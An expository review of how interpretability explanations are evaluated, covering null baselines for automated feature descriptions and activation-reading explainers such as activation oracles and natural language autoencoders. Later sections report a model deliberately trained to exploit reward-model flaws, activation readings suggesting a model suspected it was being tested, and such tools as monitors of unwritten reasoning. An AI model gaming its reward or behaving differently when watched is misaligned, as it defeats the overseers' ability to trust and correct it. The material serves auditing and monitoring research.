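Chance can therefore be the wrong baseline. Suppose, with invented numbers, that descriptions of a trained network score 0.80 on detection, where guessing gives 0.50. If descriptions of a random network score 0.75, then 0.25 of the 0.30 above chance required no learning by the subject model. Hewitt and Liang trained probes on random labels to get a similar baseline.

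### Random weights, ordinary text

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this control to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model that differ in their weights and token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the model's input.

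| Version | Weights | Token embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Random, embeddings kept | Random | Trained |
| Fully random | Random | Random, but the same whenever a token recurs |
| Step 0 | As before training | As before training |
| Noise control | Trained | A new random vector at every occurrence |

For the second and third versions, the team drew random weights with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix. It then trained separate SAEs on each version's layers. A 70-billion-parameter Llama described 100 features per SAE and scored the descriptions, mainly by fuzzing.

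In the largest model, the results for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored relatively low, and the gap between trained and random versions narrowed as the models got larger. This fits an earlier Anthropic result, in which scores clearly separated trained single-layer networks from random ones. Someone who compared trained and random versions only on a small model might wrongly conclude that the score can be trusted on large ones.

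In the three smaller models (70, 160 and 410 million parameters), scores declined overall with depth, which is relevant to the claim that later layers are less interpretable. Heap and colleagues describe this decline for the versions of each model together, including the random ones, so it isn't clear how much of it occurs in the random networks. If most of the decline occurs there, that part can't come from complicated concepts learned in late layers, because a random network hasn't learned any.

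Scores can also fall with depth because the SAE is poorly trained. For the same 1-billion-parameter model, scores showed no overall decline with depth when the SAEs were trained on 100 million tokens, as the main ones were, but fell sharply in later layers when the SAEs were trained on only one million.

### Real structure or a lenient score

The paper has had two titles, which reflect two interpretations of its result. The original was *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and the current one presents the result as a problem with the metrics.

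On the first reading, random networks contain something real to describe. A token always starts from the same embedding, and the residual stream carries that embedding forward through every layer. Random weights scramble the numbers but scramble them consistently. In a simplified version, let $z$ be a sparse list of what is present in the text and $D$ a matrix that packs it into an activation $x$, with some noise $\epsilon$. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

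$$x = Dz + \epsilon, \qquad Wx = (WD)z + W\epsilon$$

The same sparse list $z$ is still there, encoded by a different matrix, so an SAE may be able to recover it. Real networks aren't purely linear, but small simulations by Heap and colleagues suggest that random nonlinear layers can also preserve this structure, or even make activations sparser.

Each of their example features responds to a token regardless of its meaning. One, in the fully random 6.9-billion-parameter model, was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Another, from the model before training, was active on "papers", whether these were abrasive papers, student essays or a driver's documents.

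To measure this, the team calculated how a feature's activation is spread over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of the total activation that falls on token $t$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A feature active on a single token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one spread evenly over eight tokens has 3 bits. Entropy rose with depth in the trained models, while in the random ones it tended to be lower and didn't rise in the same way. Only the trained model had features that were spread over many tokens and still had high-scoring descriptions.

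The second reading is that the score is too lenient. The explainer described the "Stark" feature as nouns for people or entities with authority over something, which completely misses what the feature responds to. If descriptions like that can pass, a high average is weak evidence that the descriptions are accurate.

The noise control is evidence against the most pessimistic version of this reading. It kept the trained weights and used the same text, explainer and scorer, but its scores were near chance, so the procedure doesn't give everything a high score. A high score requires some consistent link between text and activation, and a feature for one token provides that link as well as a feature for an abstract concept does. The score may therefore be a fair measure of whether a feature can be described but a poor measure of whether the model learned anything. Heap and colleagues leave open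 that SAEs find more in trained models, and claim only that average scores can fail to show it.

### SAEs with random parts

The random structure can also be in the SAE instead of the subject model. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the subject model trained and restricted what the SAE could learn. The first half of an SAE, the encoder, determines how active each feature is, and the second half, the decoder, holds each feature's direction. The team tested three restricted versions:

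- The *Frozen Decoder* has random directions that never change.
- The *Soft-Frozen Decoder* starts with random directions, which may turn during training as long as their cosine similarity to the starting point stays at 0.8 or more.
- The *Frozen Encoder* has random encoder weights, so training can adjust each feature's threshold but not the pattern it looks for.

GPT-4o-mini described 200 features of each SAE at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. For each feature, it then read 100 passages, half of which activated the feature, and judged which ones did. Accuracy averaged 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the Soft-Frozen Decoder.

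That seems damning, but the Soft-Frozen Decoder is a weak null control for explanation scores. Its encoder was free to learn, and the encoder determines which text activates a feature, which is what the explainer describes. Its directions also had more freedom than "near random" suggests. If $u$ is the starting direction and $v$ any direction at right angles to it, training can reach

$$d = 0.8\,u + 0.6\,v$$

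which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with $v$. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The SAE can therefore learn a good deal without breaking the limit.

The Frozen Encoder is the better control here, and it did much worse, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7. The trained SAE averaged 0.90, and since no feature can score more than 1, at least two thirds of its features must have scored above 0.7. Random patterns produce some describable features, but far fewer than training does.

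The other tests also give a less uniform picture than the abstract, which says that the baselines "match" trained SAEs. One test checks how well the best single feature identifies a concept such as sentiment. Another edits features to change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others, such as its language. These are the averages over three training runs for one SAE design, with the better random starting point for the Frozen Decoder and Frozen Encoder:

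| SAE | Variance reproduced | Concept test | Editing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The abstract compares the trained SAE with whichever restricted version did best on each test, but no single version performed comparably on all of them. Across two SAE designs and three layers from two models, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance reproduced, 21 of 30 on the concept test and 20 of 30 on the editing test. The evidence better supports Korznikov and colleagues' narrower conclusion that good results on these tests aren't enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features.

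A test on artificial data also supports that conclusion. The team built activations from 3,200 known features that varied widely in frequency, and trained four SAE designs to find them. All four reproduced about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, almost all of them among the most frequent, and the fourth recovered 43%.

### Predicting without an explanation

A third kind of control keeps the subject model and removes the explanation. Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) were early to use this control, in *ALMANACS*, to test explanations of a whole model's behavior instead of a single feature's. They asked two small language models yes-or-no questions on topics such as hiring and moral dilemmas, and recorded each model's probability of answering yes. GPT-4 then predicted that probability for new questions, after reading ten similar questions with the model's answers.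 In some conditions, each example also came with an explanation.

They scored each prediction $\hat y$ of a true probability $y$ by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, for which lower is better:

$$y \ln\frac{y}{\hat y} + (1-y)\ln\frac{1-y}{1-\hat y}$$

Predicting 0.6 when the truth is 0.8 gives a score of 0.09. Without explanations, GPT-4 averaged 0.10 on one model and 0.08 on the other. With four kinds of explanation, including the model's own account of its reasoning and lists of the most influential words, the averages were 0.09 to 0.10 on the first model and 0.08 to 0.10 on the second. GPT-4 could do about as well from the examples alone, so without this control, 0.09 would have looked like evidence that the explanations helped.

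A null result like this could also mean that GPT-4 couldn't use explanations. To check, Mills and colleagues replaced the language model being explained with a simple formula they understood. A rough description of the formula improved GPT-4's result from 0.54 to 0.30 (lower is better), and the exact weights improved it to 0.16, so GPT-4 could use a good explanation. Ten human predictors, tested on part of the benchmark, also showed no clear overall benefit from any of the four methods, though some explanations helped them with the hiring questions.

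### A rule that counts marked tokens

In feature scoring, the test passages can play the role that the ten examples played for GPT-4. Chen examined fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia for 500 random features of an SAE on GPT-2 small. (Fuzzing already had a reliability problem, since its scores changed a lot when only the wording of a description changed.) In each run, a language model judged the marks in 25 passages, 20 that activate the feature and 5 that don't.

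The number of marked tokens in a passage was a clue to whether it was activating. In activating passages, the program that built them marked only tokens with at least 30% of the passage's strongest activation. In non-activating passages, it marked as many tokens as were active at all in an average activating passage, rounded up. More tokens are active at all than reach the 30% threshold, so the non-activating passages had more marks, 3.6 on average compared with 1.9. In one run, every activating passage had one mark and every non-activating passage had two.

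Chen's counting rule answers no if a passage has exactly the number of marks that the program gives to non-activating passages, and yes otherwise. It doesn't use the description or the passage's words. Its *balanced accuracy*, the average of its accuracy on activating and non-activating passages, was 0.969. The language models that had done the scoring reached 0.838.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the rule is given the non-activating passages' mark count in advance and the language models weren't. Chen therefore also tried a rule that uses only the unlabeled marks in a run and answers yes when a passage has fewer marks than the most heavily marked one. It scored 0.905. Chen had found this rule after seeing the data, so the next test, on 500 new features from the same SAE, used a preregistered rule and analysis. The rule scored 0.902 and the language models 0.844. On a small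 set of 27 runs from Gemma 2 2B, the difference was too uncertain to show which did better.

Neuronpedia doesn't store which tokens were marked, so Chen rebuilt the marks from the scoring program's code. The rebuilt version reproduced the order of the passages in all 2,030 runs examined, which is good evidence that the marks are right.

But a clue in the data doesn't mean the scorers used it. Chen removed the clue by giving the non-activating passages marks copied from activating ones, then had a 70-billion-parameter Llama score both versions. The counting rule's score dropped to 0.499, which is chance, while Llama's changed by only 0.001. Llama therefore seems not to have relied on the clue, though this wouldn't have been clear from its original score alone.

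### Knowing the passage but not the token

Token position alone can also produce a high simulation score. In Neuronpedia's stored passages, the strongest activation is on the middle token 91% of the time. A rule that predicts activity only there has an average correlation of 0.73 with the real activations, higher than most simulators achieve.

OpenAI's top-and-random sampling gives away something else. A simulator can earn credit by telling active passages from inactive ones, without knowing which token matters. Chen separates the two kinds of credit:

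$$r = \rho_{\text{within}}\sqrt{(1-B)(1-\hat B)} + \rho_{\text{between}}\sqrt{B\hat B}$$

Here $\rho_{\text{within}}$ is the correlation within passages, after subtracting each passage's average, and $\rho_{\text{between}}$ is the correlation between those averages. $B$ is the share of the variation in real activations that lies between passages, and $\hat B$ is the same share for the predictions. A predictor that gives every token in a passage the same value has $\hat B = 1$, so the first term is zero and the score can't exceed $\sqrt{B}$.

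For 400 of OpenAI's GPT-2 XL neurons, this ceiling averaged 0.288, while GPT-4's simulator scored 0.160. A simulator that knew exactly how active each passage was, but nothing about the tokens, would therefore have outscored GPT-4. No real simulator has that knowledge in advance, and a good description can legitimately help to identify the active passages. Still, a score of 0.16 could come from a description that gets the topic right but is wrong about which tokens activate the neuron.

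### The wrong description on natural text

Chen shuffled the descriptions to test whether a scorer relies on them at all, so a feature might be scored with a description written for another feature. The text came from ordinary web pages, cut so that the strongest activation could be anywhere in a passage, and half of the passages were random. The rule that always picks the middle token scored 0.003 on these passages. The simulator was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text.

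Over 49 features, Jev's average correlation was 0.331 with the real descriptions and 0.013 with the shuffled ones. The features, passages and simulator were the same, so the difference must come from the descriptions. Most of the 0.331 came from predicting the right tokens within a passage. An 8-billion-parameter Llama showed a similar gap, 0.194 against 0.019. Scores can therefore depend on a description's content, even though a simulator can score well on some test sets without using the description.

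Beating a shuffled description is a weak test, however, because even a poor description can do it. For the "stop" feature, "the word 'stop'" is too broad, but it would still score higher than a sentence about chemistry. Chen counts a score as evidence about a description only if the score with the real description exceeds that of every rule in a chosen set that ignores the description, and the score with a shuffled description does not. Jev scored well above the position rules. It also scored above the 0.166 available from knowing each passage's true average, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

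It is less clear whether the clues change which features rank highest. In another preregistered test, Jev's ranking of the 49 features on Neuronpedia's passages correlated at 0.73 with its ranking on natural text, and Chen concluded that harm to the ranking was "not shown". When Chen planted a clue in real data, the test showed no harm in any of 200 attempts, because the clue raised scores but hardly changed the order. It is therefore unknown whether the test can detect a real reordering.

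### Why passing a control doesn't make an explainer good

Each control rules out a different source of a high score. If a trained network clearly outscores a random one, the regularities of the text and the network's design can't account for the whole score. If a trained SAE outscores one with a frozen encoder, arbitrary patterns in the activations wouldn't have done as well. A score above the counting rule's can't come only from the one clue that the rule counts in the test items. A score above a shuffled description's shows that the scorer's predictions depend on which description it is given.

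These comparisons all keep the explainer fixed, and their results may depend on which explainer a researcher uses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weak explainer scores 0.75 on both a trained and a random network. A stronger one might score 0.90 on the trained network, because it recognizes abstract concepts that the weak one missed, but only 0.78 on the random network, where most features respond to single tokens and take little skill to explain. The gap would grow from zero to 0.12 although neither network changed. Heap and colleagues used one explainer, so the overlap between their scores for trained and random networks could partly reflect that explainer's limits, and they suggest trying others.

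Measuring the explainer's ability requires a crossed comparison, ideally with every control repeated for each explainer. Chen provides a small comparison of this kind, without the random networks. Descriptions by GPT-4o-mini outscored those by the older GPT-3.5 Turbo by 0.098 on Neuronpedia's passages and by 0.062 on natural text. But on natural text, GPT-4o-mini scored higher on only 30 of the 49 features, which could easily happen by chance.

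## Explainers that read activations: do they report the subject's knowledge or their own?

Nearly all the explainers discussed so far work from text or images that activate a feature. An *activation-reading explainer* instead receives the subject model's activations and answers questions about them, such as what the user does for a living or whether the model represents the conversation as a possible test. It usually describes a layer's activations at one or more tokens rather than a single feature. Reading activations directly removes the need to choose example passages, a choice that caused much of the noise in explanation scores. But the explainer is itself a language model, so a correct answer may come from the subject's activations or from what the explainer learned about the world in training.

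### Putting one model's activations into another

A layer's activation at one token is a list of numbers, like the embedding that represents a token at a model's input, so a program can insert an activation where a token would normally go. A researcher runs the subject on some text, records the activations at one layer, and writes a prompt for the explainer with a placeholder and a question, such as "What country is this person from?" The program replaces the placeholder with a recorded activation, and the explainer answers without receiving the text.

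Patchscopes and SelfIE, two methods from 2024, insert the activation of a single token into an explainer that has no extra training and is usually a copy of the subject. If the explainer is a different model, Patchscopes needs a learned translation between the two models' activations. *Latent interpretation tuning* (LIT) inserts the activations of every token at one layer and trains the explainer to answer questions about them. The training questions come from conversations in which the subject had special instructions. For instance, if the subject was told to talk like a pirate, the explainer learns to report this from the activations.

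### A baseline that only reads the text

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested these methods on questions from earlier studies, such as which currency a country uses or which sport an athlete plays. For the currency question, the subject reads a text that mentions the country, and the explainer has to name the currency. An answer counts as correct if the right word appears in its first 20 tokens.

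They compared each method with a baseline that receives the original text and the question but no activations. The subject, the explainer and the baseline were all versions of the same model, either Llama 3.1 8B or Ministral 8B, a model of the same size from the French company Mistral. These are the shares of correct answers, averaged over six kinds of question:

| | Text only | LIT | Patchscopes |
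|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.27 |

Patchscopes came last even though it had many attempts at each question. The program inserts the activation at each of the explainer's layers in turn, and the question is scored as correct if any of the resulting answers is right.

LIT must have learned from the activations that the text was about, say, the United States, since it had no other source for this. But it could have supplied "dollar" from its own knowledge. On Llama, LIT did beat the baseline on athletes' positions (0.66 against 0.59) and sports (0.84 against 0.76). The activations may have added something here, but LIT may also have scored higher because its training had taught it to answer briefly, while the baseline sometimes used up its 20 tokens before reaching the answer.

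### Rebuilding the text from the activations

An explainer doesn't receive the text, so the baseline has an advantage unless the activations contain enough of the text to replace it. To test whether they do, Li and colleagues trained another model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its activations (*inversion*). They then gave each reconstruction, along with the question, to an ordinary Llama that had never received an activation.

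With the activations of every token at layer 15, this two-step method averaged 0.64, compared with 0.61 for LIT at the same layer. The paper says that inversion always scores higher in this comparison, but its table shows LIT scoring higher on athletes' positions (0.68 against 0.58) and sports (0.83 against 0.76). With only one token's activation, the reconstructions were poorer and the best average was about 0.3. Patchscopes scored higher than that with all its attempts, but only 0.1 with a single attempt.

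The experiment shows that an explainer could answer these questions by recovering the text and then using its own knowledge, but not that LIT works this way. To find out whether an answer comes from the subject's knowledge or the explainer's, researchers need questions that the two would answer differently.

### Invented people

For this, Li and colleagues created PersonaQA, a set of biographies and interviews about people who don't exist. Each person has a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, sport, board game and kind of music. They trained the subject on these texts and left the explainer without them. In the original version, the attributes fit the names, so that a person with a Japanese name might come from Japan. In the second version, the attributes are shuffled among the people. In the third, the names and the attributes are both made up, so general knowledge is no help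 at all. These are the results for Llama, averaged over the six attributes:

| Version | Text only | LIT | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes fit the names | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Attributes shuffled | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Names and attributes made up | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

For country of origin alone, LIT's score fell from 0.72 to 0.03 when the attributes no longer fit the names. Patchscopes kept some of its score on sports and board games, where there are few possible answers and its many attempts help. When the subject had learned the shuffled attributes, the explainer's answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones. The explainer seems to have identified the name and predicted what such a person would like.

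A low score could also mean that the activations didn't contain the facts. A model that has learned someone's favourite food may not retrieve it until a question requires it. Li and colleagues checked this with a linear probe on a larger made-up dataset, with 200 people and at most ten possible answers per attribute. The probe averaged 0.25, while guessing among ten equally common answers would give 0.10. So the activations contained some of the information, but perhaps not much that was easy to read.

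They then trained the explainer on the made-up biographies too, and its accuracy rose to about the level of the probe. Taken alone, this suggests that an explainer can report the subject's facts once it has the vocabulary for them. But in a last experiment, only the explainer learned the biographies, and the subject was an ordinary Llama that had never encountered these people:

| Who had learned the facts | LIT | Patchscopes |
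|---|---|---|
| Subject only | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Both | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Explainer only | 0.27 | 0.37 |

The scores were slightly higher when the subject knew nothing. Li and colleagues argue that a faithful explainer would have scored zero here. That standard is a little strict, because an explainer that had learned the short lists of possible answers could guess some correctly, and Patchscopes had many guesses. The first row comes from the version with more possible answers, where guessing is harder. Still, LIT had only one attempt per question, and 0.27 is well above 0.10. Accuracy depended on what the explainer had learned, and the subject's knowledge made no visible difference.

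### A true answer about the wrong model

Suppose a small subject model reads a sentence about Ilse Brandt, an invented cellist. The model never learned where Brandt was born and would guess Vienna if asked. Its activation encodes the name and little else. A researcher gives the activation to two explainers and asks for the person's birthplace. The weaker explainer has never encountered Brandt and answers only that the activation concerns a musician. The stronger explainer has encountered Brandt and answers "Graz".

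"Graz" is correct and more specific than the weaker explainer's answer. But it is wrong as a report about the subject, which does not contain that fact. A researcher checking whether the subject had memorised personal details would wrongly conclude from the better-informed explainer's answer that the subject had.

The same thing can happen to an average. Suppose that an explainer recovers every name but otherwise uses only its own knowledge, giving a birthplace if it has learned one and no answer if it hasn't. Let $s$ be the share of birthplaces that the subject knows and $e$ the share that the explainer knows, and assume that knowing one doesn't depend on knowing the other. The explainer gives the right impression of whether the subject knows a birthplace in a share

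$$A = es + (1-e)(1-s)$$

of cases. With 100 musicians and a subject that knows 40 of the birthplaces, an explainer that knows 50 gives the right impression 50 times. One that knows 90 does so only 42 times. The number of true birthplaces rises from 50 to 90, but the number wrongly credited to the subject rises from 30 to 54.

If the subject knows 80 of the birthplaces, the better-informed explainer gives the right impression of what the subject knows 74 times instead of 50, even though it still reads only the names. So a stronger explainer's higher agreement with the subject doesn't show that it reads activations better. Real models tend to know the same famous facts, which makes the problem harder to notice.

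Feature descriptions have some protection against this, because a scorer uses them to predict recorded activations. A detail unrelated to when the feature is active should lower the description's score. Grading an answer about a birthplace against an encyclopedia provides no such check.

### Secrets the explainer never learned

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained explainers on a wider range of tasks than LIT uses. Besides questions about the subject's instructions, there were yes-or-no questions about texts, and an exercise in which the explainer predicts up to 20 tokens before or after the ones whose activations it receives. Their program adds the recorded activation $v_i$ to the explainer's own activation $h_i$ at each placeholder, scaled to the same length:

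$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \, \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

Each oracle was a fine-tuned copy of its subject, trained on about a million examples. The team then tested it on other copies of the subject that had since learned new facts. The oracle had no chance to learn these facts, so the design controls for the problem that Li and colleagues found.

Some of the copies played a game in which they hinted at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading the copies' internals. Other copies followed a secret instruction, which the oracle identified 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the earlier method. The original PersonaQA wasn't public, so the team built its own version with shuffled attributes. On three open models, accuracy rose from about 5% for an untrained explainer to about 14% for the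 full oracle. It was 35% on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5.

The secret-word results are good evidence that activation-reading explainers can report something only the subject has learned. The 14% is harder to interpret, because training may also have made the oracle better at guessing popular foods and sports. Running the same oracle on the original model, before it learned about these people, would show how much of the 14% is guesswork. Even if all of it comes from the subject, it is a small part of what the subject knows, since the trained copies got over 80% of the facts right on open-ended questions. Karvonen and colleagues point out that these copies did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions of the questions, so the activations may not hold the facts in a robust form.

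The oracles also answer when they have little information, because their training never taught them to express uncertainty. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) took ten answers to each secret-word question and kept only the cases in which at least eight agreed. This raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3% but left only 19.4% of the cases. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) found that agreement among twenty answers was the best guide to confidence for free-text answers.

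Agreement works for secret words because the oracle has no strong prior of its own about them. It would not help in the case of Ilse Brandt, because the stronger explainer would probably answer "Graz" all ten times.

### Questions that the text can't answer

Bauer and colleagues also tried to make inversion less useful. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but plausibly answerable from the first part's activations. Training on these questions instead of LIT's raised the oracle's score on their set of tests from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance. The score rose to 0.435 when they also used several layers at once, text written by the subject itself, and a stronger injection.

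When asked why a model was about to abandon its line of reasoning, one of the harder questions, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 from the last token's activation and 2.10 from the activations of the last 50 tokens. An ordinary copy of the model that read the whole text scored lower than 2.10, so the oracle probably got something from the activations that a reader of the text would miss. However, Bauer and colleagues call the overall gain in ability marginal and say that in many settings, reading the model's written reasoning gives the same insight as the oracle.

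Among their oracles trained on a single layer, the best one used a layer 62% of the way through the model, so explainers that read activations don't simply do worse at later layers.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He et al., 2026) took the opposite approach and made inversion an explicit step. Its explainer first reconstructs the source text from an activation, and a separate model then answers questions about the reconstruction. This recovered up to 17.1 percentage points more of the gist and 9.3 more of the detail than the strongest baseline. Researchers can also compare the reconstruction with the real text to find errors. But the method is suited to recovering what the subject has read. If the subject adds a fact that isn't in the text, the reconstruction will probably omit it, and the model that answers the questions can still answer from its own knowledge.

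An oracle can also fail to report information that the activations contain. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) therefore measures separately whether a concept can be decoded from an activation and whether the oracle reports it. If an oracle never reports deception, that is weak evidence that the subject's activations contain nothing about it.

### Descriptions that have to rebuild the activation

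Another way to keep an explainer tied to the subject is to restrict what passes between them. In *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025), one network compresses the subject's activations into a short list of active concepts, and a second network, the explainer, has to use that list to predict the text that follows. A researcher can check which concepts an answer was based on. But the explainer is still a language model, and if one of the concepts is a person's name, it may add information about that person from its own training.

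Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* use ordinary sentences as the bottleneck. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the subject together. One writes a description $z$ of an activation $h$, without any question to answer. The other reads only the description and produces a reconstruction $\hat h(z)$. With $\bar h$ for the average activation, the measure of success is the share of variance that the reconstruction explains:

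$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h(z) \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2}$$

The autoencoders in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8. In principle, this training discourages an explainer from adding its own knowledge. If a description mentions Graz but the activation doesn't encode it, the reconstruction should be less like the original activation. Inversion is also limited because descriptions have fewer than 500 tokens and the team trained on longer texts, although the descriptions sometimes quote a sentence from the text.

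In practice, the check is weak. Deleting a true claim from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but only on average, and the rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly flat throughout training. General themes were more reliable than details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a royal chronicle that the text didn't mention. The chronicle exists, so the explainer probably again added something from its own knowledge. Claims that were repeated at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be correct.

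Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that an unprompted description is better evidence than an answer to a question. Asking whether the subject represents the user as a Russian speaker already gives the explainer a plausible answer.

They also tested whether the tool could expose a hidden objective. The subject was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit flaws in the reward model, the system that graded its answers. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study of these flaws. AI agents that investigated the subject with an autoencoder could find the cause of its behaviour without access to the training data. Some descriptions named the Oxford study.

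However, the explainer began as a copy of this subject, so its own weights had also absorbed the documents, as the paper acknowledges. This may not matter to an auditor, since anything the explainer inherited was in the subject too. But a description that names the study doesn't prove that the activation encoded it. There is some evidence that the activations contributed. If the explainer had relied only on what its weights had absorbed, it should have produced similar descriptions at different layers, but autoencoders trained on a later layer of the same subject mentioned individual flaws and not the general idea of exploiting the reward model. A more direct test would start the explainer from a copy made before the hidden training.

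A similar question arises over whether a model suspects that it is being tested. Descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations suggested that it did in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, compared with 4% of ordinary coding sessions. On seven of those 10 evaluations, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. But the explainer might recognise a well-known benchmark from the activations even if the subject had not inferred that it was being tested. One description called the text "Consistent with swebench task format", which refers to a popular coding benchmark.

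A better control changes the subject's activations but keeps the prompt the same. When the team added a direction associated with being tested, the descriptions showed more signs of suspicion on all six evaluations they tried. Subtracting the direction reduced those signs. The explainer's familiarity with benchmarks can't easily account for this, although the steered model's responses may also have changed.

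Two explainers that read the same activation may report different things. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gave the same activations to an autoencoder and an activation oracle, and their outputs shared only a minority of their concepts. Models that had to pick the true account of what the subject was doing did somewhat worse with the oracle's answers than with the autoencoder's.

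### Useful for monitoring, but not as the main defence

Anthropic's interpretability team has made such tools a larger part of its work. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may catch fewer problems as the model does more of its thinking without writing it out. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Lindsey adds that methods that inspect activations directly can already help find problems this reading may miss, but they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

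These two uses differ in what happens after the explainer answers. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English messages. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model had represented the user as a native Russian speaker well before it replied. The team searched the training data and found faulty examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. The explanation only had to suggest where to look, and a false one would have wasted some time. If the tool were the main safeguard, nobody would be looking for problems missing from its explanations.

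## A larger explainer or a more similar one?

An explainer that reads activations may add facts from its own knowledge, which is misleading when the subject doesn't know them. If the explainer closely resembles the subject, its additions are more likely to be things the subject would have said anyway. A small model might therefore explain itself better than a much larger model would. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that built PersonaQA, tested this idea in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They use *privileged access* to mean any advantage a model has over other models in explaining itself.

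### Three tasks and a translation between networks

The team fine-tuned explainers on three tasks and kept the subject's weights fixed.

In *feature description*, the explainer receives a direction from one of the subject's layers and describes the text that activates it. It was trained to produce Neuronpedia's descriptions of SAE features. Each new description received a simulation score, shown here multiplied by 100.

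In *activation patching*, a program runs the subject on "Paris is the capital of" but replaces the activations at one token with those from "Rome is the capital of". The answer may change from France to Italy or stay the same. The explainer receives the sentence, where the activations were replaced, and the inserted activations, and predicts whether the answer will change and, if so, to what.

*Input ablation* uses multiple-choice questions with an added hint, such as "Hint: B". The explainer predicts whether removing the hint would change the subject's answer and, if so, what the new answer would be. For this task, the explainer receives only text, not activations.

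Inserting an activation into the explainer's input is simple when the two models have the same width, meaning that their activations are lists of the same length. Llama 3.1 8B has a width of 4,096 and Llama 3.1 70B has one of 8,192, so the larger model needs a *projection*, a matrix that converts one list into the other:

$$v' = \Pi_\ell\, v, \qquad \Pi_\ell \in \mathbb{R}^{8192 \times 4096}$$

Each layer $\ell$ of the subject has its own projection matrix $\Pi_\ell$. The team trained one version of the 70B explainer with randomly initialized projections. For another version, the team first fitted the projections on web text to bring each converted activation $\Pi_\ell h^{\text{subject}}$ as close as possible to the activation $h^{\text{explainer}}$ that the 70B model produces at the same token.

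### Llama 3.1 8B against a model nine times its size

Explainers trained only on SAE features, but the team also tested them on full activations, which contain everything that a layer holds at one token, and on the difference between the activations for two contrasting sentences. These are the scores with Llama 3.1 8B as the subject:

| Explainer | SAE features | Full activations | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|
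| Llama 3.1 8B (the subject itself) | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 44.6 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 42.7 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, pre-trained projection | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, random projection | 39.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B without training, best of five | 36.4 | 43.3 | 21.0 |
| Description of the nearest training feature in the layer | 29.4 | 40.7 | 28.6 |

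On full activations, the subject outscored the 70B model by 37.1 points when the projection was randomly initialized. Pre-training the projection closed 21.2 points (57%) of that gap without changing the explainer's size or model family. Most of the original gap therefore came from the 70B model's difficulty in reading the activations rather than in describing them.

The random version also had an unusual handicap. To save computing power, the team fine-tuned the 70B model with *low-rank updates*, which add a correction made from two thin matrices to each weight matrix, and it treated the projections in the same way. If $R_\ell$ is the random starting matrix, training can only reach

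$$\Pi_\ell = R_\ell + B_\ell A_\ell$$

where $B_\ell$ and $A_\ell$ are thin, so most of the randomness remains. A random matrix of this shape doesn't destroy any information, but it leaves the explainer to learn an unfamiliar code from SAE features alone.

The projection may account for part of the remaining 15.9 points too. On full activations, the aligned 70B model did worse than copying the description of the nearest training feature, which is hard to attribute to a lack of ability. On SAE features, the kind of input it had trained on, it matched the subject. This tie could also be a ceiling effect, because the Neuronpedia descriptions that both explainers learned from score only 43.3. A better alignment might therefore close more of the gap. Li and colleagues write that they matched activations from the same layer, but the small model has 32 layers and the large one has 80. If they matched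 layers by number, they paired the small model's top layer with one only 40% of the way up the large model.

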